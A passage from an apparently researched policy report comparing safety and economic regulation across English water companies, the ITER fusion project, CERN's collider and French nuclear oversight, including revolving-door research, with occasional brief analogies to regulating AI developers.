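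Ofwat says foreign water companies are not a ready substitute for domestic ones, because geography, regulation and company size differ too much. The rail regulator had less choice, but its methods all indicated large savings. Since each method had a different weakness, their agreement is better evidence than any one of them alone.

### Companies that test their own sewage

Yardstick competition and the enforcement of pollution limits both depend on companies reporting truthfully. Since 2009 the Environment Agency, which issues pollution permits in England, has made water companies test the treated water that leaves their sewage works and report the results. The agency delegates less to the companies than the FAA does to Boeing employees, because it still judges for itself whether the companies comply.

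*Monitoring and operator self-monitoring*, by the trade body Water UK, describes the safeguards. Companies must take samples at random intervals, on different days and times, and send them to independent accredited laboratories. The staff who run a sewage works get no notice of a test. The agency audits the results and makes unannounced inspections, which more than doubled in 2025.

The random timing matters most. Suppose a sewage works breaks its limit on one day in 20. Twelve samples taken on random days have a 46% chance of including at least one bad day. If the staff can predict the bad days and avoid testing on them, the chance falls to zero, even though every laboratory result is genuine. Chubu's earthquake data misled the Japanese regulator in much the same way, because the company left some of it out.

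Water companies have cheated too. In 2019 Ofwat found that Southern Water had manipulated its sampling for years and misreported its performance. The company agreed to pay £126 million in penalties and customer rebates.

The Environment Agency could take water sampling back from the companies more easily than the FAA could take over certifying a flight control system, because sampling requires staff and transport but no knowledge that only the company has. The obstacle is mostly money, which governments can provide if they want to.

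Ministers have promised to end self-monitoring. According to a UK Government summary, the Commission had recommended improving it through automation, third-party checks and more inspections. Water UK also wants to scrap self-monitoring because the public doesn't trust it. This makes sense, because an honest company gains little from reporting good results that nobody believes. When an MP asked for a date, the water minister said the government was still developing the replacement, "Open Monitoring" (Hardy (2026), in *Water Companies*).

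The replacement will give the public data in near real time, but automatic monitors can't yet replace all sampling. Water UK points out that the new river monitors are not precise enough to check chemicals such as ammonia against the strict limits in permits, and that they measure only some of the pollutants the permits cover.

### What the comparisons missed

The Commission concluded in July 2025 that Ofwat had relied too heavily on data and statistical models and had paid too little attention to how individual companies built infrastructure, managed their finances and looked after their pipes. It accepted that comparing companies was necessary to protect customers from monopoly power, but thought Ofwat had taken the method too far.

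As with Fannie and Freddie, comparison can't reveal a failure that all the companies share. Maintenance shows this most clearly. In the four-company example, suppose every company skips £10 of repairs per customer. Their costs fall to £90, £85, £80 and £75, and each one's price falls by £10 at the next review. No company looks unusual, so the regulator thinks the industry has become more efficient. A company that then wants to resume its repairs looks expensive. A regulator comparing AI developers that use similar methods could also miss a failure they share.

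Ofwat had some warning of this in 2008, when it made the companies revalue all their assets. The results implied that they needed to charge customers considerably more for wear and tear. Ofwat was not satisfied with the evidence and raised the charge for only some companies. It has not required a full revaluation since. It told the Commission that another one would be burdensome, and that a resilient company can raise money from lenders and shareholders if it needs more for maintenance than customers currently pay.

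Thames Water shows how hard it is to judge a request for more money. In the 2024 review, Ofwat cut the company's allowed return by £141 million because it thought the business plan was inadequate. The plan had asked for more maintenance money, and Ofwat found the supporting evidence insufficient. Yet by Ofwat's own measures, Thames had the least healthy assets in the industry. Ofwat was right to be suspicious, since every monopoly has a reason to exaggerate its needs, but it had few other ways to check whether Thames was exaggerating. Some companies and investors told the Commission that Ofwat's engineering expertise had declined, and the water regulators do not routinely inspect projects to check that companies have delivered them.

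Some of the criticism came from companies that wanted higher allowances, and Ofwat disputes parts of it. Ofwat told Parliament that it did not reject any scheme in its 2019 review on the grounds that it would raise bills. The Commission acknowledged that, until recently, governments had encouraged Ofwat to scale back its oversight.

"Capture" seems the wrong word for this failure, because companies described Ofwat as adversarial and distant. Because Ofwat could set most allowances from a spreadsheet, it could resist the companies' arguments, but it also learned little about the state of their pipes.

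### The reform in December 2026

The Commission recommended that supervisors should get to know each company and that their judgement should carry about as much weight as the statistical models. The government largely accepted this in its white paper *A new vision for water* (Defra, January 2026). It plans to abolish Ofwat and create a single water regulator with a chief engineer and a supervisory team for each company. The new regulator will keep comparison as one of its tools. It will also set aside money that companies can spend only on maintenance, which would make it harder for them to pass off skipped repairs as efficiency.

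Closer supervision should help with the problems that comparison missed, but it increases the risk of cultural capture, because officials will spend years working with the same managers. The Commission suggested a published approach to supervision, a common manual and staff who check that supervisory teams are consistent. In November, MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee were still "particularly concerned" about capture in their report *Reforming the water sector* (2026). They asked for robust recruitment rules, audits by the environment department and independent analysis from regional authorities. They also wanted the regulator to verify the companies' data. The economist Dieter Helm objected in *Water after the Cunliffe Commission* that none of the Commission's proposals seriously addressed public trust.

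Some changes have started without new legislation. The Environment Agency's *Why water regulation is changing* (2026) describes specialist staff dedicated to each water and sewerage company. In November, ministers asked mayors and council leaders to set up eight regional water councils, which will identify local priorities and influence planning (Hardy (2026), in *Regional water councils*).

The main reforms need a Water Bill, which the government promised for 2026 but had not published by 2 December, according to the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*. The opposition party also cited the Environment Agency's ratings for 2025, in which the nine large English companies earned 16 of a possible 36 stars, the lowest total since the ratings began in 2011. Severn Trent earned four stars, while Thames and three others earned one each. That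 gap is a good argument for keeping comparison, because a one-star company cannot easily claim that nobody could do better.

Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) reports that the planned Bill would also remove the limits, all below 3%, on how much of a large water company the government may own. If the state took over a company, the new regulator would have to be tough on a business owned by its own government, much as the FHFA has to be with Fannie and Freddie.

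The government can already apply to put a failing water company into special administration, which keeps the water running while an administrator restructures or sells the business. As with Railtrack, this makes it possible to remove the owners without closing an essential service. The MPs want the government to make special administration a real threat to companies that refuse to change. In early December the government had still not decided whether to use it on Thames Water, which had about £20 billion of debt and, according to the Liberal Democrats, was at risk of running out of cash by the end of the year.

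## ITER and CERN: national safety regulators and one-of-a-kind international laboratories

Regulators can still compare 14 water companies in England and Wales, even after mergers, but they have nothing similar to compare with ITER or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The LHC is a particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory on the French–Swiss border. Some people cite CERN as a model for an international AI laboratory. Governments give such organisations legal immunities so that the host country cannot control a project that many countries pay for, but those immunities can also keep out safety inspectors. ITER's founders put the project under French nuclear safety law, whereas CERN writes its own radiation rules and lets two national authorities check its work.

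### ITER's treaty and licence

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold an extremely hot gas, or plasma, away from the walls. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power, ten times the power used to heat the plasma, for more than six minutes. Part of its fuel, tritium, is radioactive, and the fusion reactions release neutrons that make the surrounding metal radioactive too.

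China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006. According to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), Europe contributes 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the others contributes 9.1%, mostly by supplying parts.

*Safety at ITER* (Poole, 2011) explains that ITER is an international organisation, like CERN and the United Nations, but agreed to go through French licensing. Article 14 of the ITER agreement requires it to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, public health and several related subjects. According to the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*, this is because the work is nuclear. France also has a stake in the result because it will take over the site and dismantle it when the experiments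 end, using a fund that ITER builds up while it operates.

In November 2012, a French decree authorised ITER to create a basic nuclear installation, France's legal category for large nuclear facilities, but did not approve every later step. A year later, the French nuclear safety authority (ASN) set further conditions, including hold points, in its *Décision no 2013-DC-0379* (2013). Under one hold point, ITER needs ASN's agreement before it assembles the tokamak inside the cryostat, the large steel container that surrounds it.

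This hold point comes just before ITER welds together the first two of the nine sectors that form the plasma chamber, or vacuum vessel. ITER considers this step irreversible. The hold point also made it urgent to settle whether the concrete slab supporting the tokamak could carry the finished machine. ASN had let ITER pour the slab in 2014 on condition that ITER prove this later.

### The refusal of January 2022

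In February 2021, ITER asked ASN to release the hold point. ASN and IRSN, the public institute that gives it technical advice, examined the file for almost a year. On 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) refused in a three-page letter to ITER's director-general.

| What ASN found | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| The planned neutron exposure over ITER's life exceeded the maximum used for the design | Parts could become more radioactive than the design allowed for |
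| The radiation maps did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive over time | ITER had not shown that workers in and around the nuclear buildings would be safe |
| The design of the radiation shielding was unfinished | Shielding is heavy, and the slab has to support it |
| The model of the building left out recent changes in weight, an extreme earthquake, and gaps that had opened between the slab and some of its earthquake bearings | ITER could not show that the structure would hold |
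| The first two vessel sectors were the wrong shape in places | The planned methods for welding them and inspecting the welds might not work |

The first four problems are connected. More neutrons may require more shielding, which would add weight to a slab ITER has already poured. If the slab cannot take the weight, ITER may have to accept less shielding and restrict how it runs the machine. ASN therefore wanted a finished design before it would judge any part. It told ITER to make no hard-to-reverse changes to the misshapen sectors, and suggested a thorough design review with outside contributors.

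ASN depended on ITER for nearly all of its data, and ITER had itself reported some of the uncertainties. But ASN could check ITER's work without knowing more about plasma than ITER's physicists. It could compare ITER's planned neutron exposure with the limit in ITER's own design, and ask whether the model of the building included everything inside. Regulators of ordinary reactors are also familiar with concrete, welds and earthquakes. A regulator can learn a lot by checking a firm's figures against each other, even when it has no similar firm to compare. This won't reveal an error that affects all the figures, though.

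In its letter, ASN told ITER that assembly could not begin and that it would need a completely new file. ITER's public account was much milder. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, wrote that ASN had asked for "some further clarifications". Perrier hoped to provide the key answers by the middle of the year and said that the refusal had not affected the schedule so far.

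### What the refusal cost in time

ITER now expects to start using deuterium and tritium, its full fusion fuel, in 2039 instead of 2035. According to slides by Becoulet, it also expects to reach full magnetic energy in 2036 instead of 2033. The new plan has no direct equivalent to the best-known milestone in the old one, a first plasma in December 2025. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, the 2016 plan began with a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, while the new one begins with a research phase at up to 15 megaamperes, 150 times as much current.

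ASN's refusal caused an unknown, perhaps small, part of this delay. When ASN refused, ITER still needed several months to prepare the second sector, so it could not have started welding at once. By November 2022 ITER had also found that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which protect the very cold magnets from heat. About 23 kilometres of such piping run across the shields' panels, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). ITER's new director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* that ITER had no choice but to lift out the module it had already installed. The pandemic had also caused delays, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that negotiations over a new path to a licence added to them.

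ASN's letter did not mention the cracked pipes, so ASN should not be credited with finding them. But if ITER had already welded the first sectors together, removing them for repair would have been much harder. A hold point can therefore protect a project from faults the regulator doesn't know about, by delaying a step that is hard to reverse until more of the work has been checked.

### Licensing one phase at a time

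ITER's 2024 plan changed what the regulator would have to approve, and when. ITER had concluded that it could not yet produce a convincing safety case for the machine's whole life, partly because nobody knows exactly how much radioactive dust the plasma will create or how much tritium the walls will trap. It therefore proposed to prove safety in stages, using what it learns in one phase to justify the next.

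The first phase will use hydrogen and deuterium, without tritium. The second will add tritium but, according to Becoulet's slides, limit neutron exposure to about a hundredth of the lifetime total. Results from the second phase will support the safety case for the full programme. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, expects hold points and updated safety reports as the programme proceeds. ITER also changed the material of the chamber's inner wall from beryllium, which is toxic, to tungsten, partly to make licensing easier.

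Licensing ITER in phases is sensible because the machine has no predecessor, and some of the evidence does not exist until it runs. But the regulator then makes its hardest decisions last. Refusing the final phase would disappoint seven members that had paid for decades of work, and ITER could reply that the earlier phases had gone well, even though they involved far less radioactivity.

Assembly already raises a version of this problem. ITER originally meant to start by welding two sectors together, but it now plans to put all nine in place and weld them at the same time. It installed the sixth in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed on 25–26 November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027. ASNR, the regulator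 formed when ASN and IRSN merged in January 2025, still has to authorise the welding. In its report on 2025, ASNR expected ITER to apply in 2026. ITER could have most or all of the ring in place before ASNR decides. It could still lift the sectors out, but removing nine would be far more expensive and embarrassing than removing one.

ASNR did grant one ITER request in April 2026, exempting the vacuum vessel from the rules for pressure equipment. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) explains that electromagnetic forces on the vessel's walls are much larger than the pressure of its cooling water, and that French law already exempts equipment for which pressure is not a significant design factor. ASNR's own experts had studied the request, and the public had two weeks to comment. As conditions of the exemption, an accredited third party must check the manufacture and installation of safety-related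 parts of the vessel, including repairs, and ITER must set limits for defects in the welds between sectors.

ITER chooses that third party, which therefore has a milder form of the conflict of interest that Boeing's unit members face. Otherwise the decision doesn't look like capture, because ASNR gave a physical reason that any engineer could check. ITER has 12 months to list the vessel's safety requirements and must include the list in its file for the hold point. The file may therefore not be complete until about April 2027, when the last modules are due.

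ASNR has also kept criticising ITER. After five inspections in 2025, it found that ITER's records of safety-related work needed to improve and that ITER was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes.

A host state has therefore been able to stop a prestige project that many governments fund, and has kept this hold point in force since January 2022. Maintaining it was easier because ITER supplies no electricity and had reasons to wait because of its own faults. ITER could also continue other work despite the refusal, so the French government never had to choose between accepting a weak safety case and closing the whole project.

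### CERN's agreement with France and Switzerland

The LHC's 27-kilometre tunnel crosses the French-Swiss border several times. From 2000 France oversaw the LHC under a special convention modelled on its rules for basic nuclear installations, so CERN was once closer to ITER's position. In November 2010 France, Switzerland and CERN replaced their separate arrangements with a joint agreement on radiation protection and the safety of CERN's installations.

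Under this agreement, the French nuclear safety authority and the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health examine CERN's safety documents and visit its sites together. Their joint work covers radiation protection, radioactive waste and the transport of radioactive material. CERN applies one set of rules on both sides of the border, so a technician's duties do not change partway along a tunnel that crosses it.

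CERN keeps the most important powers. It writes the rules, taking account of French and Swiss law, and it authorises its own accelerators. The two authorities can recommend changes, but they have no equivalent of the hold point that stopped welding at ITER. They have some leverage, because CERN needs French and Swiss facilities to dispose of its radioactive waste, and both countries help govern CERN as member states.

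CERN's smaller radiation hazard partly justifies its lighter supervision. An accelerator stops producing new radiation almost as soon as the beam is off, and the LHC has no stock of tritium fuel. But the LHC has other hazards. In September 2008, nine days after it first circulated a beam, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel and damaged dozens of magnets. Nobody was hurt, but the machine did not restart for 14 months.

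### The collider safety reviews

Some physicists had speculated that the LHC might create microscopic black holes, and critics feared that one could survive and slowly consume the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Radiation inspectors had no obvious way to judge such claims, so CERN itself commissioned reviews of them.

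In a 2003 report, six physicists, most of them from outside CERN, found no conceivable threat. CERN then asked a second group to update this work. Four of the group's five members worked at CERN, and the fifth worked at a Russian institute. Their report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice, Mangano and colleagues, 2008), reached the same conclusion. A panel from CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, whose members are outside scientists, then endorsed it.

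The main argument relies on cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth since it formed. When a cosmic-ray proton of energy E strikes a proton at rest, the energy available to make new particles is about √(2E × mc²), where mc² is the proton's rest energy, roughly 0.94 billion electronvolts. A cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts therefore gives about 14 trillion electronvolts, the LHC's design energy. The 2008 group estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays at least this energetic had struck the Earth, while the LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. The Earth had therefore already undergone more than 100,000 times as many such collisions as the LHC would ever produce.

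Critics found a gap in this argument. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. One made by a cosmic ray would keep most of the incoming particle's momentum and travel at almost the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, it could cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds and do no harm, in which case the Earth's survival would prove little about the LHC's safety.

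Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed this in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If such black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see are very old. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The evidence from distant stars avoids this problem because people could still observe that those stars had vanished.

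### Courts and conflicts of interest

Opponents of the LHC asked several courts to stop it, and none did. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to issue an emergency order, and a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit by Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho. The Hawaii court found that the United States had paid for too little of the LHC to make it a major federal action under environmental law. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue.

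Germany's Constitutional Court came closest to assessing the scientific claims, also in 2010. It rejected a complaint because the applicant had not coherently explained how the experiments could destroy the Earth, and it held that the scale of the alleged harm did not excuse this. No court heard experts on both sides and decided who was right about the physics.

The law professor Eric Johnson objected to this outcome in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), though he did not claim that the LHC was dangerous. Almost everyone qualified to judge the danger was a particle physicist, and almost every particle physicist stood to gain from the LHC through a job, a research programme or the standing of the field. Johnson also pointed out that the case for safety had changed. Physicists first argued that colliders could not make black holes at all, then that any black holes would evaporate, and then that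 dense stars showed they were harmless. He argued that judges who cannot assess the physics can still assess the people and institutions behind it, by asking about conflicts of interest, groupthink and past mistakes. Downer found FAA staff doing something similar with Boeing's engineers.

The physicists replied that nobody has to trust them, because they published the argument and outsiders can check it. This reply is strong for the basic comparison with cosmic rays, because the formula is in undergraduate textbooks and the counts come from detectors that CERN does not run. CERN therefore could not have hidden this evidence, whereas Chubu could deceive Japan's regulator because it alone held the discarded earthquake simulations.

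The reply is weaker for the argument from dense stars, because checking it requires calculating how a black hole would grow inside a planet and inside a star under theories with extra spatial dimensions. Far fewer people can do this, and many of them belong to the community that Johnson thought had a conflict of interest. Mangano also sat on the 2008 safety group, so the group relied partly on one of its own members' work.

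The chance of a mistake in a safety review matters even if everyone involved is honest. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argues that when a safety argument yields a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may account for most of the risk. Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the review contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is about one in ten million, or 100 times the review's estimate. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions lowers this risk far more than having another reviewer approve the same report.

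## French nuclear safety: staffing a regulator when one company employs most of the experts

Checking an operator's safety argument with a second one requires people who understand the first, and in nuclear power most of those people work for the operator. Électricité de France (EDF) runs all 57 of France's power reactors. From 2001, the French state funded a public institute, IRSN, to check EDF's work for the safety authority, ASN. In January 2025, the state merged the two bodies into ASNR, which now has to decide on ITER's welding.

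### How ASN and IRSN divided the work

ASN had about 500 civil servants, who inspected plants, wrote technical rules and granted or refused most permissions. The government kept the largest decisions, such as whether EDF could build a reactor. IRSN had 1,800 staff but no power to stop anything. Its director-general, Jean-Christophe Niel, told a hearing of the French Parliament's science and technology office that 25 to 30% of IRSN's work was support for ASN and 40% was research (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 196*, 2024). The rest was radiation monitoring and advice to other authorities, including the defence ministry. If staff were divided in the same proportions, about 450 to 540 people were examining files for ASN, roughly as many as ASN itself employed.

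EDF first sent ASN a file making its case, for example for running an old reactor for another ten years, and ASN passed the technical questions to IRSN. The institute's specialists questioned EDF's engineers, argued over the answers and wrote an opinion. On difficult subjects, ASN also consulted permanent groups of experts before it decided. According to ASNR (2025), IRSN delivered 399 documents to ASN in 2024, including 179 expert opinions, and the expert groups held 22 plenary meetings.

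These reviewers need a lot of skill because French rules mostly set safety objectives and let the operator choose how to meet them. A reviewer can't just check EDF's design against a list. The regulator also raises questions that EDF has not yet raised itself. Since 2023, for instance, it has pressed EDF to study how irreplaceable parts will age in reactors that might run for more than 60 years.

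The plans for Gravelines, on the northern coast, are an example of this dialogue. EDF wants to build two reactors of a new design, the EPR2, on ground that is soft to a great depth. In an early review, ASNR raised concerns about the foundations. EDF responded with more detailed data on the subsoil and new material on the foundation design, according to ASNR's *S'adapter à un contexte en évolution* (2026). The review was still open in March 2026, and EDF had changed its case for the foundations but not necessarily the foundations themselves. ASNR at least raised its concerns early, whereas at ITER, ASN let the project pour its slab and prove later that it was strong enough.

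### The regulator's own experiments

To check a calculation properly, a reviewer needs a way to redo it. French specialists simulate reactors with two computer codes, CATHARE for normal operation and minor incidents and ASTEC for severe accidents. Both codes need experimental data, and if only the operator has the laboratory, the reviewer has to use the operator's results.

ASNR has its own laboratories. In November 2026 it opened a facility called PASTIS to study passive safety systems, which cool a reactor through natural effects such as convection and condensation, without human intervention. Designers of small reactors rely heavily on these systems. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) describes two test rigs. One measures the pressure water loses as it flows through a pipe, with and without a pump, and the other studies how steam condenses on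 a cold wall. The state paid €9 million for the project. Companies have not settled their designs yet, so ASNR chose experiments that don't depend on any one design. It should therefore have its own data by the time the companies apply for permission.

Japan's regulator had nothing like PASTIS to check Chubu's earthquake simulations against. But PASTIS will not be wholly separate from the industry, since ASNR's researchers already collaborate with EDF's. The collaboration saves money and gives ASNR access to people who know the subject, but a mistake in shared data could appear in both EDF's safety case and ASNR's check of it.

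### The arguments over the merger

The government announced in February 2023 that it would abolish IRSN, and Parliament passed the law in May 2024. The government argued that a single independent body would strengthen control of nuclear safety, pool scarce skills and speed up reviews as EDF's new reactors added to the workload, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Olivier Dubois, an ASN commissioner, gave a more specific reason at the 2024 hearing, saying that inspectors who find damaged concrete at a plant could report it directly to concrete researchers.

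CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a trade union paper, sets out the main objection to the merger, which is that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. Suppose IRSN thought a pipe needed replacing and ASN was inclined to let EDF keep it. While the two were separate, ASN had to overrule another institution to allow this. In a merged body, a manager who knows what the board wants can ask for a softer draft, and outsiders may never learn that anyone disagreed. The objection resembles Laffont and Martimort's argument for two regulators, although in France only ASN could make decisions.

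In a joint statement quoted in Batinfo's *Nuclear safety the unions denounce a too sudden and harmful reform*, unions also warned that the merger would destabilise both organisations just as the reactor programme restarted. Niel told the hearing that every audit had found the existing system worked well. He had run both bodies, ASN for ten years and then IRSN, so his view carries some weight, though he was also defending the institute he led.

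Maxime Laisney, a deputy who had obtained the confidential report behind the reform, said it showed a wish to accommodate operators that wanted less demanding safety rules. Laisney is a critic of the reform, but the law's title does give its purpose as meeting the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry, an odd purpose for a law about a safety regulator.

Parliament and ASN tried to keep some of the old separation. ASNR's internal rules were to distinguish the staff who assess a file from those who decide on it, and to provide for publishing expert opinions. Publication could preserve much of what the separate institute offered if ASNR promptly publishes opinions that conflict with its decisions.

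### ASNR's first two years

ASN (2025) called building one information system for the merged regulator "colossal and costly" in the short term. It expected the new ethics committee and Scientific Council, both required by law, to be in place in early 2025. The ethics committee first met on 11 December 2025, and the council still did not exist in March 2026. At that point ASNR had yet to reorganise its main technical departments, so for its first year the former ASN and IRSN teams mostly worked side by side as before.

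This makes the results so far hard to interpret. ASNR finished the technical review of the first two EPR2 reactors, at Penly in Normandy, in early 2026 and found nothing that would block them. The review gives the merger's supporters little evidence of faster decisions, because reviewers had already examined the design's basic safety options in 2019 and the teams have barely reorganised since the merger. There is also little evidence yet of the disruption the unions feared. A team of foreign regulators will audit ASNR in 2027.

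At the end of 2025 ASNR had 2,126 staff, including 367 qualified inspectors, according to ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026). That is about 37 people for each of EDF's reactors, but they also cover hospitals, fuel factories, transport and research. ASNR still buys outside help. La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ASNR invited bids from independent firms to examine EDF's environmental impact study for Gravelines.

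ASNR also wants to stay connected to the industry. In *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, its director-general, Gupta (2026), calls movement of staff between ASNR and the companies it controls essential, because specialists are scarce and the exchange spreads knowledge and a safety culture. Whether he is right depends on how people behave when they are considering their next job.

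### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave to join the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

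Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, and how the same firm fared with different examiners. This accounts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could not easily pick strong applications from firms they liked.

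Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra grants per 100 applications. They also granted 6.2 to 11% more patents to firms that might have hired them, meaning those in the same postal district as their later employer. The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

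Tabakovic and Wollmann think a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern without a secret deal. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that whistleblower protection does little against an unspoken exchange.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who prosecute companies for false accounting, seem to behave differently. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases the SEC filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms. The study measured how tough the lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

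SEC lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. When the future employer was three-quarters of the way up the range of specialisation rather than in the middle, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. These firms probably wanted people who knew how to build a strong case, which gave lawyers who hoped to join one a reason to show that they could.

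Some results, however, were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. A bigger limitation is that deHaan and colleagues could see only cases the SEC had filed, so their data would not include a lawyer who, as a favour to a future employer's client, never brought a case.

Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, also found that senior federal regulators who moved between government and business enforced more strictly than those who did not. An official who wants an industry job is therefore not necessarily soft on the industry, because the effect depends on what the employer wants from the people it hires.

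### When there is only one employer

The penalties that tough SEC lawyers won fell on the clients of the law firms that hired them, not on the firms themselves, and a strict SEC makes a good defence lawyer more valuable. Patent examiners, by contrast, decided on applications from the firms they hoped to join. An industry with one firm is more like the patent office, because the firm that might hire the official is also the one a strict decision would hurt.

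Suppose a private job would be worth an extra €200,000 to a nuclear engineer over her career, and ten companies are equally likely to hire her. If she offends one, she loses a tenth of her chances, worth €20,000, and may impress the other nine. If there is only one company, offending it could cost her the whole €200,000, with no other employer who might be impressed.

The effect may be smaller than this. EDF needs people who can predict what the regulator will object to, and an engineer who has never objected to anything would be less useful for that. She may also have less influence than a patent examiner, whose name appears on the front page of every letter. At ASNR, five commissioners make the main decisions, and they serve single six-year terms. EDF is also not quite the only employer, since the fuel company Orano and the state's atomic research agency need nuclear specialists too.

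I would guess that the regulator's staff stay tough where the firm can recognise good work and become more lenient where nobody else is looking, for example in choosing which problems to pursue. This would be difficult to test. Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency by comparing how examiners treated their future employers with how they treated other firms. That comparison is impossible with only one firm, so the same bias could exist without showing up in the data.

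Two studies of utilities come closer to the French situation, because most utilities are local monopolies. *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) uses a mathematical model to show that a regulated firm can perform better when officials move to jobs there. A utility may hesitate to make a long-term investment if officials could cut its prices once it has spent the money. Officials who may later work for the utility have less reason to do that. Customers benefit if the investment was worthwhile, but the same incentive could lead officials to protect a bad one.

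*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) tested explanations for the behaviour of American state utility commissions. Leaver rejected capture and found that the data fitted officials who made decisions that kept interest groups quiet to avoid criticism. Banning such officials from later industry jobs would change little, because they are worried about complaints rather than future salaries.

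### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness when there is one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Salaries, every year | The firm can outbid the regulator for the few people it most wants |
| Cooling-off periods | Fewer or less able recruits | A ban on joining the firm may be close to a ban on the profession |
| Rotating resident inspectors | Lost knowledge of each plant | Every plant belongs to the same company |
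| Fees levied on the firm | Higher bills for the firm's customers | The regulator's income depends on one payer |
| University and foreign experts | Consultancy fees and travel | They may not know the design, or may work with the firm |
| A public laboratory | Buildings and research staff | Politicians can easily postpone research |

Raising pay enough to keep staff may cost less than it sounds. If the roughly 500 people who review files each needed €30,000 more a year to stay, the cost would be €15 million, about 4% of ASNR's €380 million budget for 2025. A gap of this size is plausible, since American patent examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Government AI institutes face similar competition for staff from developers. Higher pay helps most with people who would like to stay but can't afford to, and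 does little to keep the few specialists for whom a large company will pay almost any salary.

Cooling-off periods temporarily bar officials from taking certain jobs or contacting their old agency. These restrictions are often narrow. When the SEC's head of enforcement joined a law firm, he could not appear before the SEC for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC enforcer joins major law firm* notes that he could still advise clients behind the scenes.

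Staff also plan around the rules. Some restrictions on American federal employees' later jobs begin once their salary passes a threshold. Using payroll data on 22 million federal employees, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that an unusual number earned just under the threshold, apparently to avoid the restrictions. Raising officials' pay can therefore conflict with restricting their later jobs, because it can push them over the threshold they were trying to stay below.

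The usual objection to limiting where a regulator's staff can work next is that good people will refuse to join. The study suggests that this effect is tiny across the federal government. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, tightening the limits would reduce the supply of staff by only 0.14%, and removing them would make officials almost 3% more lenient. But most federal employees have many possible employers. A reactor engineer whom the law keeps away from EDF for three years may have to leave the field, so the loss of staff in France could be far higher. ASNR instead considers departures case by case. The ethics committee gives an opinion if managers seriously doubt that a new job is compatible with someone's work over the previous three years.

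Resident inspectors work permanently at a plant, so they notice things that a visitor would miss. Moving them every few years limits the friendships they form with its managers. But each new inspector has to learn the plant, and Japan rotated its officials too quickly for them to understand reactors. Where there are several companies, rotation also lets an inspector move to a different one, but in France it would only move her from one EDF site to another.

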